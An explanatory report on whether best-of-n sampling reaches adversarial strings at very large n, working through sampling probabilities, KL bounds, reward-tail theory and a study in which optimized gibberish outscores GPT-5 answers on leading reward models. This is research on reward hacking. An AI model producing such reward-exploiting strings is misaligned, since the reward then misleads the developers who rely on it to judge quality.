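# Whether Best-of-n Sampling Reaches Adversarial Strings When n Is Astronomically Large

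## What best-of-n does and what it means to reach an adversarial string

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. In an early use, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) sampled many summaries of the same Reddit post and kept the one that scored best. Some papers call the method rejection sampling or reranking.

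The language model that supplies the samples is called the base model. It writes in tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, it assigns every token a probability given the prompt and the text so far, and the sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. This repeats until the sampler picks an end marker. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a fixed prompt, the base model therefore defines a probability distribution over strings, and best-of-n takes n independent draws from it.

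The scoring model is a reward model. Developers collect comparisons in which people, or other AI systems, pick the better of two answers, and they train the reward model to predict those choices by giving each answer a single number, called its reward. The reward stands in for quality but can be badly wrong, and some strings that any reader would call nonsense earn very high rewards. An adversarial string is one whose reward is far above its real quality, and in most of what follows it is nonsense of this sort. Since a language model gives every string some probability, and best-of-n always keeps the highest reward in the sample, it seems bound to return gibberish once n is large enough, but it matters a great deal how large n has to be.

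Suppose a base model can give only three outputs to some factual question: a wrong answer with probability 0.3, the right answer with probability 0.699, and a string of junk with probability 0.001. The reward model ranks the right answer above the wrong one, but ranks the junk above both. With n = 4, best-of-n returns the right answer 98.8% of the time. It returns the wrong answer only if all four draws are wrong (0.8%), and the junk if it turns up even once (0.4%). With both models unchanged, best-of-n returns the junk half the time at n = 693 and more than 99% of the time at n = 5,000.

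Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give the general rule behind these figures. Let F be the probability that a single draw has a reward no higher than that of some output y, and let F⁻ be the probability that its reward is strictly lower. The best of n draws scores no higher than y exactly when all n draws do. So, if no two outputs tie on reward, best-of-n returns y with probability

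Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

For the right answer in the example this is 0.999⁴ − 0.3⁴, which is the 98.8% above.

### How many draws a rare string takes

Take any set of strings whose total probability under the base model is p. One draw misses the set with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of hitting it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on the product np. It is about 63% with n = 1/p, about 95% with n = 3/p, and about 1% with n = 0.01/p. As a working rule, n must therefore be about 1/p. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives the same condition for the output with the highest reward, that n must exceed one over its probability. Beirami and colleagues reach it through a procedure that keeps drawing until an answer clears a reward threshold. If a single draw clears it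 with probability w, the expected number of draws is 1/w.

The p in the rule is the total probability of all the adversarial strings, because it doesn't matter which of them turns up. A million strings of probability 10⁻²⁰ each therefore count as one target of probability 10⁻¹⁴. The value of p is also specific to each prompt, and averaging over prompts can mislead badly. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled a small reasoning model on a set of leg-counting puzzles. The model solved 4% of them on a single attempt and 40% within 1,024 attempts. If every puzzle had had a 4% chance of success, 1,024 attempts would have solved practically all of them. On most of the puzzles, the chance of success was too low for 1,024 attempts to produce a correct answer.

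Applied in reverse, the rule gives only an upper bound on the probability of success per sample, p, when a search fails. Wu and colleagues calculate that if 8,192 independent samples contain no success, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 0.00037, or roughly 3/n. A search of that size cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁵ from one of 10⁻⁵⁰. Because that difference determines how large n must be to reach an adversarial string, direct sampling alone cannot settle the question in this report's title, and someone has to compute or estimate p.

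### No output becomes more than n times likelier

There is also a ceiling on what selection can do, and it needs even less argument. Best-of-n cannot return y unless y is among the n draws. Each draw produces y with probability p, so the chance that at least one of them does is at most np. Best-of-n therefore returns y with probability at most np, whatever the rewards are. The same holds for any set of strings. (The exact formula agrees: Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ factors into p times a sum of n terms, none of them larger than 1.)

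The reward does not appear in this bound. Best-of-n favors a string with a reward of a billion no more than one that barely beats the rest, because the reward model only ranks what the base model has already generated. If the base model gives all adversarial strings together a probability of 10⁻³⁰, then best-of-1,000,000 returns one of them with probability at most 10⁻²⁴, however flawed the reward model is. The limit applies to good answers too. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the central premise of methods like this one as the base model already putting non-negligible probability on high-reward responses, since sampling can only find responses the base model can already produce.

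*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the bound in another form. It bounds the Rényi divergences between the best-of-n distribution and the base model. These are a family of distances with a parameter called the order, and a higher order puts more weight on the outputs that selection has boosted most. As the order goes to infinity, the bound tends to ln n, the logarithm of the factor n.

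In plain best-of-n, the maximum factor by which an output can become likelier than under the base model rises with every extra draw, but it is possible to fix this factor and let n grow. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant that approximates a random draw from the top 1/M of the base model's outputs by reward, for some chosen M. In the limit, no output can become more than about M times likelier, however many samples are used. The paper proposes this variant because outputs that are unlikely under the base model are also more prone to undeserved reward.

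### Why the answer to "eventually" is yes

Suppose there are finitely many possible strings, the base model gives each one a probability above zero, and one string, y*, has a higher reward than all the others. Best-of-n returns y* whenever it is among the n draws. If the base model gives y* probability p*, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p*)ⁿ. Since p* is above zero, (1 − p*)ⁿ tends to 0 as n grows, so the probability of returning y* tends to 1.

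The proof's assumptions are mild. The set of possible outputs is finite because vocabularies and context windows are finite. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) justifies the same assumption this way. With V tokens in the vocabulary and outputs of at most H tokens, there are fewer than (V + 1)ᴴ⁺¹ strings. Finiteness matters because an infinite set of strings might have no highest reward. The proof also assumes positive probabilities, which come from the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw token scores into probabilities. As Wu and colleagues note, a softmax over finite scores gives every token a positive probability, and therefore every finite string that the generation rules permit. If several strings tie for the highest reward, little changes. Best-of-n then ends up at one of the tied strings, and p* is their total probability.

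So if the highest-reward string is nonsense, best-of-n provably returns nonsense in the limit. But the proof does not estimate the size of p*, so it does not show whether any physically feasible n comes near 1/p*.

### Counting the budget in nats

Probabilities as small as 10⁻³⁰ are easier to handle as logarithms. The surprisal of a string with probability p is ln(1/p), measured in nats. Because a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its surprisal is the sum of their surprisals. For example, a token with probability one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9 nats, so ten such tokens have a total of 69 nats. Since n must be about 1/p, ln n must be about as large as the string's surprisal.

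A second quantity in nats runs through the literature on best-of-n. The KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the output away from the base model. To compute it, take an output that best-of-n returns, form the logarithm of its probability under best-of-n divided by its probability under the base model, and average over all such outputs. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post by Hilton and Gao that OpenAI published in April 2022, treats it as the amount of optimization that has taken place. For best-of-n the standard formula is

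KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which for large n is one nat less than the budget. A short calculation produces it. Replace each output by its rank u, a number between 0 and 1 that says what share of the base model's outputs it beats. Under the base model u is uniform; the largest of n uniform numbers has density nuⁿ⁻¹; and the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Budget, ln n (nats) | KL formula (nats) | Where this n comes up |
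|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | smallest setting in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| 64 | 4.2 | 3.2 | WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by browsing |
| 2,048 | 7.6 | 6.6 | largest run in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| 10⁴ | 9.2 | 8.2 | a string of probability one in ten thousand |
| 60,000 | 11.0 | 10.0 | the OpenAI post's estimate for matching reinforcement learning |
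| 10¹³ | 30 | 29 | ten trillion draws |

Each tenfold increase in n adds only 2.3 nats of KL. According to the OpenAI post, this is the method's main limitation. In tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL of around 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to reach the same KL.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* and several later papers treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound, and Mroueh proved the bound again under weaker assumptions. The calculation with u assumes that outputs form a continuum, so there is always a slightly better output to select. But each real string has its own nonzero probability, and once best-of-n is returning the highest-reward string, raising n further can't improve the output. Beirami and colleagues illustrate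 this with a fair coin, with a higher reward for one side. The true KL never exceeds ln 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate as long as the n draws are very unlikely to contain the same string twice, which is usually the case for long answers and ordinary n.

Another of their examples has five possible outputs, of which the best-scoring has probability 10⁻⁴ and the other four share the rest equally. The KL levels off early and climbs again only as n nears 10⁴, when the rare output starts to turn up. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats, while direct calculation gives 1.8, yet best-of-n already returns the rare output in nearly one run out of ten. Because the KL is an average over outputs, it can stay low even when the probability of one output has risen almost a thousandfold. The product np is therefore a better guide to whether best-of-n reaches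 an adversarial string.

### Can it appear, will it appear, will it win

"Reaching" an adversarial string can mean several things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

A sampler's support is the set of strings to which it gives a probability above zero. With a plain softmax, the support contains every string that fits within the length limit, so membership tells us almost nothing about whether a string will appear in a given number of samples. Wu and colleagues observe that many correct solutions lie so deep in the tail of a model's distribution that they are "effectively invisible under finite sampling", so they count a problem as accessible only if its chance of success exceeds a stated threshold. We can call the strings likely to appear at least once within a given sample budget the effective support. It grows with n but excludes strings whose surprisal is well above ln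 n.

Even if an adversarial string appears among the samples, best-of-n won't return it if another sample has a higher reward. Let p be the probability of an adversarial string y, and let q be the total probability of all outputs with a higher reward than y. Best-of-n can return y only if y is drawn before any better-scoring output, so the chance of returning it is at most p/(p + q) for every n. If y has probability 10⁻⁹ and higher-scoring outputs have a total probability of 10⁻⁶, then y is returned less than one time in a thousand, because with few samples it rarely appears, and with many samples a better-scoring output usually appears too. Those better-scoring outputs may be good answers, or they may be fluent exploits, which are readable answers that earn more reward than they deserve. A nonsense string with a very high reward can lose to either kind as long as the higher-scoring outputs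 are more probable than it is.

An adversarial string can still win even if the reward model is accurate on average. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model's quality by its mean squared error over the base model's outputs. An output of probability p contributes only p times its squared error to that mean. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.001 can therefore score an output of probability one in a million as 1 instead of 0. The paper's worst case for best-of-n relies on such outputs, which are overrated and too improbable to affect the average much, but are drawn once n is large. In that construction, the loss in true quality grows with the square root of n. The construction shows that reward models can fail this way, but experiments are needed to find out how actual reward models score nonsense.

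## Gibberish that a leading reward model prefers to good answers

Experiments show that real reward models can score nonsense far above good answers. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for nonsense that would score highly on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. They searched in two settings, A and B, and tested the results on 100 prompts ranging from factual questions to creative writing. Each setting produced eight responses per prompt, or 800 responses, each up to 2,048 tokens long. For comparison, they also scored one answer per prompt from OpenAI's GPT-5 and sequences of 2,048 tokens picked uniformly at random. They then repeated the experiment on a reward model from the same family, built on Qwen3-8B.

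| Text scored | Llama version: mean reward | Llama version: share above the GPT-5 answer | Qwen version: mean reward | Qwen version: share above the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Uniformly random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimized gibberish, setting A | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimized gibberish, setting B | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

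The two reward models use different scales, so their rewards can't be compared. On the Llama version, all 800 responses from setting B scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Rewards also varied little among the eight responses to each prompt. The worst scored +42.78 on average, and the best +44.54.

These strings are obvious gibberish. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, and the response from setting B consisted of repeated programming identifiers, scraps of several languages and stray punctuation. The reward model gave it +43.75 and gave GPT-5's story +30.63.

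For setting A on the Llama version, Zhang and colleagues also truncated the strings at every 256 tokens and scored the prefixes. The shortest prefixes had negative rewards on average, and no prefix of up to 1,792 tokens reached the GPT-5 average of +17.48. Between 1,792 tokens and the full 2,048, the average reward jumped from about +7 to above +30. Best-of-n would therefore have to sample more than the first seven-eighths of such a string to get a high reward, and every extra token adds to the surprisal. But the search optimized only whole responses, so the result doesn't rule out short strings with very high rewards.

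### How rare such strings are among random ones

The random sequences give a first estimate of how common high-reward nonsense is. On the Llama version, none of them beat the GPT-5 answer. If there were 800 of them, the same number as the optimized strings, the 3/n rule from the previous section puts the true share of random sequences that beat that answer below about 0.4%.

On the Qwen version, about 8 of the 800 random strings (1%) beat GPT-5's answer. The likeliest explanation is that GPT-5's answer to a single prompt scored unusually low, and all eight random strings for that prompt beat it. The eight strings for a prompt differed little from each other, scoring between −9.05 and −6.87 on average, about 16 points below the typical GPT-5 answer. For the optimized strings, success depended mostly on the prompt. In setting B, 743 of the 800 responses beat GPT-5 on the Qwen version, and all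 743 belonged to 94 prompts, which had only 752 responses between them. The 1% therefore probably doesn't mean that a hundred random strings would usually include one that beats GPT-5, and it is weak evidence that random strings ever earn rewards like those of the optimized ones.

The spread among random strings allows a rough estimate of how much rarer than 1% these strings are for the Llama version. The lowest reward among eight random strings averaged −4.16 and the highest −2.33. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, this gap implies a standard deviation of about 0.64. A reward of +43.78 is then more than 70 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of roughly 10⁻¹¹⁷⁰. The normal approximation is unreliable that far from the mean, but the figure illustrates how such strings could be extremely rare and still numerous. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000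 tokens, so there are about 10¹⁰⁴⁶⁰ sequences of 2,048 tokens. Even at a density of 10⁻¹¹⁷⁰, more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ of them would score above +43.78. The search results show only that such strings exist, and the random baseline shows only that they make up less than about one in 250, so their true density could lie almost anywhere between zero and that limit.

In setting B, Zhang and colleagues also scored scrambled text before any optimization. Its average reward was −18.15, much lower than that of random tokens, yet 9 of 800 scrambled responses (1.125%) beat the GPT-5 answer, while no random sequence did. The scrambled text's rewards must therefore have been more spread out, so a low average for one kind of gibberish doesn't rule out a few high scores. Because a base model doesn't sample nonsense uniformly at random, the fraction of random strings that score highly is not the probability that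 best-of-n depends on. The next section estimates that probability.

### When gibberish would be the likelier winner

Let G(t) be the probability that a single draw from the base model is gibberish with a reward above t, and let H(t) be the probability that it is fluent text with a reward above t. Now choose t so high that only one of the n draws is likely to pass it. If exactly one does, that draw wins, and the probability that it is gibberish is

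G(t) / (G(t) + H(t)).

The number of draws, n, cancels out when gibberish is compared with fluent text, so a larger n only raises the threshold at which the two are compared. Gibberish becomes more likely to win once n is large enough to reach thresholds where G(t) exceeds H(t). If there are no such thresholds, fluent text remains more likely to win however large n becomes.

Suppose that fluent answers to some prompt have normally distributed rewards with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. These figures are made up, but they plausibly place the average GPT-5 answer in the top 7% of fluent text. The reward of +43.78 is then 6.76 standard deviations above the mean. A fluent answer would exceed it with probability about 7 × 10⁻¹², or about once in 140 billion draws.

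Suppose also that all the gibberish above +43.78 has a total probability of 10⁻³⁰. Fluent text is then about 7 × 10¹⁸ times more likely than gibberish to produce a draw above that score. Neither is likely to appear in a billion draws. In a trillion, a few fluent answers will probably have scored above +43.78, and gibberish almost certainly won't have. Gibberish would need a total probability above 7 × 10⁻¹² to be the more likely winner at this score. Under the same assumptions, fluent text exceeds setting A's average reward of +33.64 about once in 900,000 draws, so gibberish at that level would need a probability above one in a million.

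The result is very sensitive to the assumed curve. With a standard deviation of 4 instead of 5, fluent text exceeds +43.78 with probability 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and with a standard deviation of 6 the probability is 9 × 10⁻⁹. The prompt matters even more. GPT-5 scored +30.63 on the dog story, 13 points above its average. If fluent answers to that prompt were centered on +30.63 with a standard deviation of 5, about one in 230 would close the 13-point gap and outscore the gibberish at +43.75, and best-of-1,000 would usually find one.

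Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze the same kind of contest between correct and incorrect answers. If both groups have normally distributed rewards, the group with the larger standard deviation eventually wins, even if its mean is lower. They estimate the n at which it catches up as

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

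The same reasoning applies to fluent text and gibberish if the calculation accounts for how rare gibberish is. Assume that fluent rewards have mean 10 and standard deviation 5, as before, and that gibberish rewards have mean −3 and standard deviation 10. If the two kinds were equally common, their tails would cross at a reward of +23, and about one draw in 200 from either group would exceed that. (The formula gives 29 draws, but it is intended only as a rough scale.) If only one draw in a million is gibberish, the tails cross at about +45.5, and reaching that reward takes around 10¹² draws. The rarity of gibberish greatly increases the number of draws needed, but the tails still cross as long as gibberish has the wider spread.

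Random tokens don't meet this condition. On the Llama version, their rewards have a lower mean than those of fluent text and a tiny spread of roughly 0.64. If both sets of rewards followed bell curves, random tokens would never catch up. The optimized strings beat fluent text anyway because they form a separate group, not the upper end of the random tokens' bell curve, and no calculation from that curve's mean and spread could have revealed them.

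### If fluent rewards have a ceiling

There are finitely many fluent strings, so one of them has the highest reward, and H(t) is zero above that reward. The normal curve can't be exactly right, because it implies that fluent text can earn any reward if the sampler draws long enough.

Assume this ceiling lies at +35, between the average rewards of settings A and B, and the rest of the curve is unchanged.

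| Reward threshold | Fluent text above it, normal curve | Fluent text above it, ceiling at +35 |
|---|---|---|
| +17.48 (GPT-5 average) | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| +33.64 (setting A average) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| +43.78 (setting B average) | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 0 |

With the ceiling, any gibberish that scores +43.78 beats every fluent answer, and its probability no longer has to exceed 7 × 10⁻¹². If that probability is 10⁻³⁰, the chance that best-of-n returns gibberish approaches 1 as n grows. Without the ceiling, and with the gibberish scoring no higher than +43.78, that chance would never rise above about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

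The sampler needs about 10³⁰ draws to find such a string with or without a ceiling, although the ceiling does change which string wins as n goes to infinity.

Many systems limit rewards to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, so fluent text and gibberish may approach the same maximum. Yano and colleagues cover this case too, and the outcome depends on how often each kind of text scores just below the maximum. Suppose a draw has probability δ² of being fluent text with a reward within δ of the maximum, and probability 10⁻¹² × δ of being gibberish with a reward that close. At δ = 0.01, fluent text is ten billion times more likely. The two probabilities are equal at δ = 10⁻¹², where both are 10⁻²⁴, so gibberish eventually becomes the more likely winner, but only after roughly 10²⁴ draws.

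*Best-of-Tails* estimates how quickly the candidates thin out near the maximum reward. For each prompt, it takes the gap between every candidate's reward and 1, inverts the gaps so that the smallest become the largest, and applies the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how slowly a tail declines, to the top K candidates. The estimate is noisy if K is small, and reflects the middle of the distribution instead of the tail if K is large. It also covers only the candidates that the sampler has drawn, so if none of them is gibberish, it measures only the tail of fluent answers.

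### Heavy and light tails

Papers on reward models usually describe these contests in terms of heavy and light tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, such as when the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an output and X is the reward model's error. They mainly study reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's probabilities to raise the reward, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model. The penalty is meant to keep the model where the reward can be trusted. They prove that if rewards under the base model are heavy-tailed, the penalty can fail completely,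 because some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. When the heavy tail comes from the error and true quality is light-tailed, such policies may be no better than the base model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proof works by moving a little probability onto extreme rewards. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The cost in KL is roughly

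(c/t) × ln( (c/t) / P(U > t) ).

If c = 100 and t = 1,000,000, one output in 10,000 is extreme. When P(U > t) = 1/t³, the original probability of an extreme output was 10⁻¹⁸, and the KL divergence is 10⁻⁴ × ln(10¹⁴), or about 0.003 nats. When P(U > t) = e⁻ᵗ, the same gain requires about 100 nats. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme rewards are common enough that making them more frequent adds very little KL divergence.

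Best-of-n can't achieve this with so little KL divergence. To raise the probability of an event from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁴, it needs at least 10¹⁴ draws, because it can't make any event more than n times likelier. The KL formula for that many draws gives 31 nats, about ten thousand times the KL divergence of the tailored policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* is therefore mainly a warning about reinforcement learning, and its central theorem doesn't carry over directly to best-of-n sampling.

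*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) makes this difference precise for sub-Weibull rewards, whose probability of exceeding x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants. A θ of 2 corresponds to the normal distribution, and any θ below 1 allows heavy tails, though not power laws. The reward best-of-n can reach grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). With θ = 1/2, going from a million draws to a trillion raises this limit only fourfold. The paper concludes that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart in this setting. However, the bound applies only to the reward, and the true quality of what best-of-n returns can still fall back to the base model's average.

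Two other theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* do address quality, and they fit best-of-n better. They apply to outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold t, which is roughly how best-of-n selects the top 1/n. Both require error and quality to be independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of true quality is sufficiently lighter, the average quality of the selected outputs approaches the base model's average as t grows. If the error tail falls fast enough, as a normal tail does, and quality has no upper limit, the selected outputs' average quality grows without limit.

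The difference is easiest to explain when quality is either 0 (bad) or 1 (good). If an output scores s, the error was s − 1 if the output is good and s if it is bad. The score multiplies the odds that the output is good by the ratio of the probability densities of those two errors. At a score of 10, that ratio is about 13,000 for a normal error with standard deviation 1, 2.7 for a Laplace error with scale 1, whose density falls exponentially, and 1.5 for a power-law error whose density falls as 1/x⁴. At a score of 100, the normal ratio is about 10⁴³, the Laplace ratio is still 2.7, and the power-law ratio is 1.04. With the power-law error, a very high score is therefore almost no evidence of quality, because the error needed to give a bad output that score is nearly as likely as the error needed for a good one.

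Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version for bounded quality. As n grows, the quality of the selected output approaches the best available if the error is normal, levels off if it is Laplace, and returns to the average of a random draw if it is heavy-tailed. In examples where half the outputs are good, the share of good selections levels off at 73% with Laplace error and returns to 50% with power-law error. Kwa and colleagues saw the same contrast in a simulation with n up to 65,536, where quality rose throughout with normal error. With log-normal or moderately heavy-tailed error, it rose at first, then started to fall between about n = 100 and n = 1,000 in five of six combinations.

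All of this assumes that errors are equally large on good and bad outputs, and gibberish badly violates that assumption. A string of code fragments that scores +43.78 has almost no quality and an enormous error, while the errors on ordinary answers may be modest. Gui and colleagues show that if the error is normal but its standard deviation depends on quality, best-of-n converges on the quality level with the largest standard deviation. If the worst outputs have the largest standard deviation, enough sampling makes the result worse than a random draw, even though the errors are light-tailed.

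Heavy tails in the reward are also less informative about best-of-n than they seem. Replacing every reward by its exponential turns a normal distribution into a heavy-tailed one, but best-of-n still returns the same output because the order of the candidates hasn't changed. The result depends on how the tails of gibberish, fluent exploits and good answers compare with each other, which is the same under any order-preserving rescaling.

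### What measurements of reward tails can rule out

To see which kind of tail real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues tested Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, each starting from five random tokens and running up to 133 tokens. They then compared the rewards with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator.

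Starling's rewards for the texts by Llama were close to normally distributed, with a longer tail on the low side. The Pythia model's rewards for random tokens were also close to normal. Starling's rewards for random tokens were skewed towards the high side and had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the plots were consistent with either a light or a heavy tail. The paper gives more weight to the Llama texts because they resemble what a real base model would produce, and concludes that the reward models appear light-tailed. It treats this as evidence, but not proof, that their errors are light-tailed too.

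A sample of 16,000 gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000. Gui and colleagues quantify this limitation for two reward models that differ only in how the top fraction δ of their scores relates to true quality. The average quality from best-of-n differs between the two by at most nδ times the full range of quality. The difference is too small to notice until n is about 1/δ, so no finite sample can guarantee that quality keeps rising for larger n.

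A heavy-tailed error distribution can also look light-tailed until n is large. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with n up to 512, errors from a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom made quality fall, while errors from one with 30 degrees of freedom did not. Both distributions are heavy-tailed, but the second takes far more draws before it lowers quality.

Because sampling explores the extreme tail poorly, Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards from Starling. The best one scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340 nats. A policy that copies Llama 99% of the time and outputs this string the other 1% has a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats, but its average reward is less than 0.03 higher. Ordinary selection would raise the reward much more at the same KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that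 they searched a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and that stronger methods might find rewards high enough to change the conclusion.

The 2026 experiments support half of that caution. On a newer reward model with a much better benchmark record, Zhang and colleagues found strings that scored more than 26 points above good answers on average, so a modest best result from one search is no evidence that higher rewards don't exist. This doesn't overturn the finding of light tails, because how heavy a tail is depends on how much probability the base model puts above each reward, and the search was free to find strings that the base model rarely produces. Zhang and colleagues report the strings' scores, but how often an ordinary base model would produce them remains an open question.

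The assumed reward curve for fluent answers shows how likely a gibberish string would have to be to compete with them. A string at +43.78 lies 34 points above the curve's mean of 10. Favoring fluent answers with higher rewards until the whole curve moved up by 34 points would require 22.8 nats of KL. A policy that always returned the gibberish string would have a KL equal to that string's surprisal. If the surprisal were 1,340 nats, the figure for the best string against Starling, the policy would need far more KL to reach the same reward. To need less KL than the fluent answers, the gibberish would need a surprisal below about 23 nats, which means a probability of at least one in 8 billion for the entire string.

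## How much probability a model gives to twenty nonsense tokens

The base model assigns probability to a gibberish string one token at a time, so the string's total probability depends on how much the model gives to tokens that make no sense in context. Twenty such tokens in a row are enough to show the scale of the numbers involved.

At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, usually a few hundred to a few thousand long. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, describe how the model turns this list into probabilities. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score called a logit. The softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

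pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, because e to any finite power is above zero. With three tokens and logits of 10, 0 and −10, the probabilities are 0.99995, 0.000045 and 0.000000002. The difference between two tokens' surprisals equals the difference between their logits, so a token whose logit is 20 below the most likely token's has a surprisal 20 nats higher.

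### A hard floor in Gemma 2

Some models put an explicit limit on how low a token's probability can go. Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a family of open models that pass each final logit z through the function 30 × tanh(z/30). The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the capped logits stay between −30 and 30. The vocabulary has 256,128 tokens. A token's probability is lowest when its own logit is −30 and every other token's is +30, and it is then

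e⁻³⁰ / (e⁻³⁰ + 256,127 × e³⁰) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³².

In Gemma 2, a token's log probability is never below about −72.5 nats, so the log probability of a twenty-token string is never below about −1,449 nats. Best-of-n would therefore need at most about 10⁶²⁹ draws to have a good chance of producing any particular twenty-token string.

The cap affects real outputs. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal states, used an approximation that had a median error of 2.1–5.6% on models without a cap. On Gemma 2, the median error was 28%, and the cap accounted for most of the difference. Some raw logits must therefore be large enough for the cap to reduce them noticeably.

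The floor is the probability of a single disfavored token when the other 256,127 are all equally likely. Ordinary text is nothing like this, so the floor is not an estimate of how probable a nonsense token is there. If instead one token has a logit of 20 and takes nearly all the probability, while the nonsense tokens have logits of −5, each nonsense token has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹. Models without a cap also have a floor, because a normalization step limits the length of the hidden state and so the size of any logit, but that floor must be calculated from each model's weights.

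### Why training leaves some probability on nonsense

A language model is trained to predict the next token of real text, and its loss on each token is the negative log of the probability it gave that token. If it gave zero probability to a token that then appeared, the loss would be infinite. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) argues that models therefore leave a little probability on every token, because they can't determine exactly which tokens are impossible in each context. The paper suggests that training on each text only once may add to this, since each training step then uses new text.

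A short calculation shows how much hedging pays. Suppose that a fraction r of the tokens in real text are unforeseeable, such as typos or debris from broken web pages. The model sets aside a share m of its probability for such tokens and spreads it evenly over a vocabulary of V. This choice contributes

−(1 − r) ln(1 − m) − r ln(m/V)

to the average loss, and the sum is smallest when m = r. If one token in a thousand is unforeseeable, the best m is 10⁻³. Setting that much aside costs only 0.001 nats on an ordinary token. A model that set aside 10⁻¹² instead would pay an extra 20.7 nats every time something unforeseeable appeared.

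The share m is the junk mass, the part of the next-token probability that a model spreads over tokens that make no sense in context. Hewitt, Manning and Liang describe a language model as a mixture of two distributions:

model = λ × (true distribution) + (1 − λ) × (nearly uniform distribution).

Hewitt and colleagues assume that λ is close to 1, and give 0.8 as an example of the lowest value it might take. With λ = 0.8, up to 20% of the probability could go to the nearly uniform part, and a nonsense token in a vocabulary of 128,000 would get at most about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. They call the mixture an idealization and use it to explain why samplers do better when they cut off unlikely tokens. They assume how much probability the nearly uniform part gets instead of measuring it. They also assume that models smooth less in contexts with many plausible continuations, which they describe as probably their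 most tenuous assumption.

Finlayson and colleagues identify the limited size of a model's hidden state as one of many sources of error. The smallest Gemma 2 model computes logits for 256,128 tokens from a hidden state of only 2,304 numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently. When the model raises one token's logit, it also changes the logits of other tokens whose rows in the matrix that computes the logits point in a similar direction. If the true log-probabilities across many contexts have more independent dimensions than the hidden state can express, the model must get some of them wrong. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck. In Finlayson and colleagues' example, the older model GPT-2 XL continues the word "Taylor" and gives some implausible tokens more probability than plausible ones.

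Because of errors like these, a model probably gives some nonsense tokens much more than an equal share of the total probability on nonsense tokens, and others much less.

The same paper also argues that a model accurate about every sensible token has little total probability left for nonsense. If the model never underestimates a sensible token's log-probability by more than δ, the sensible tokens together keep at least e^(−δ) of the probability, so all the nonsense tokens together get at most 1 − e^(−δ). That limit is about 9.5% for δ = 0.1 and 0.1% for δ = 0.001.

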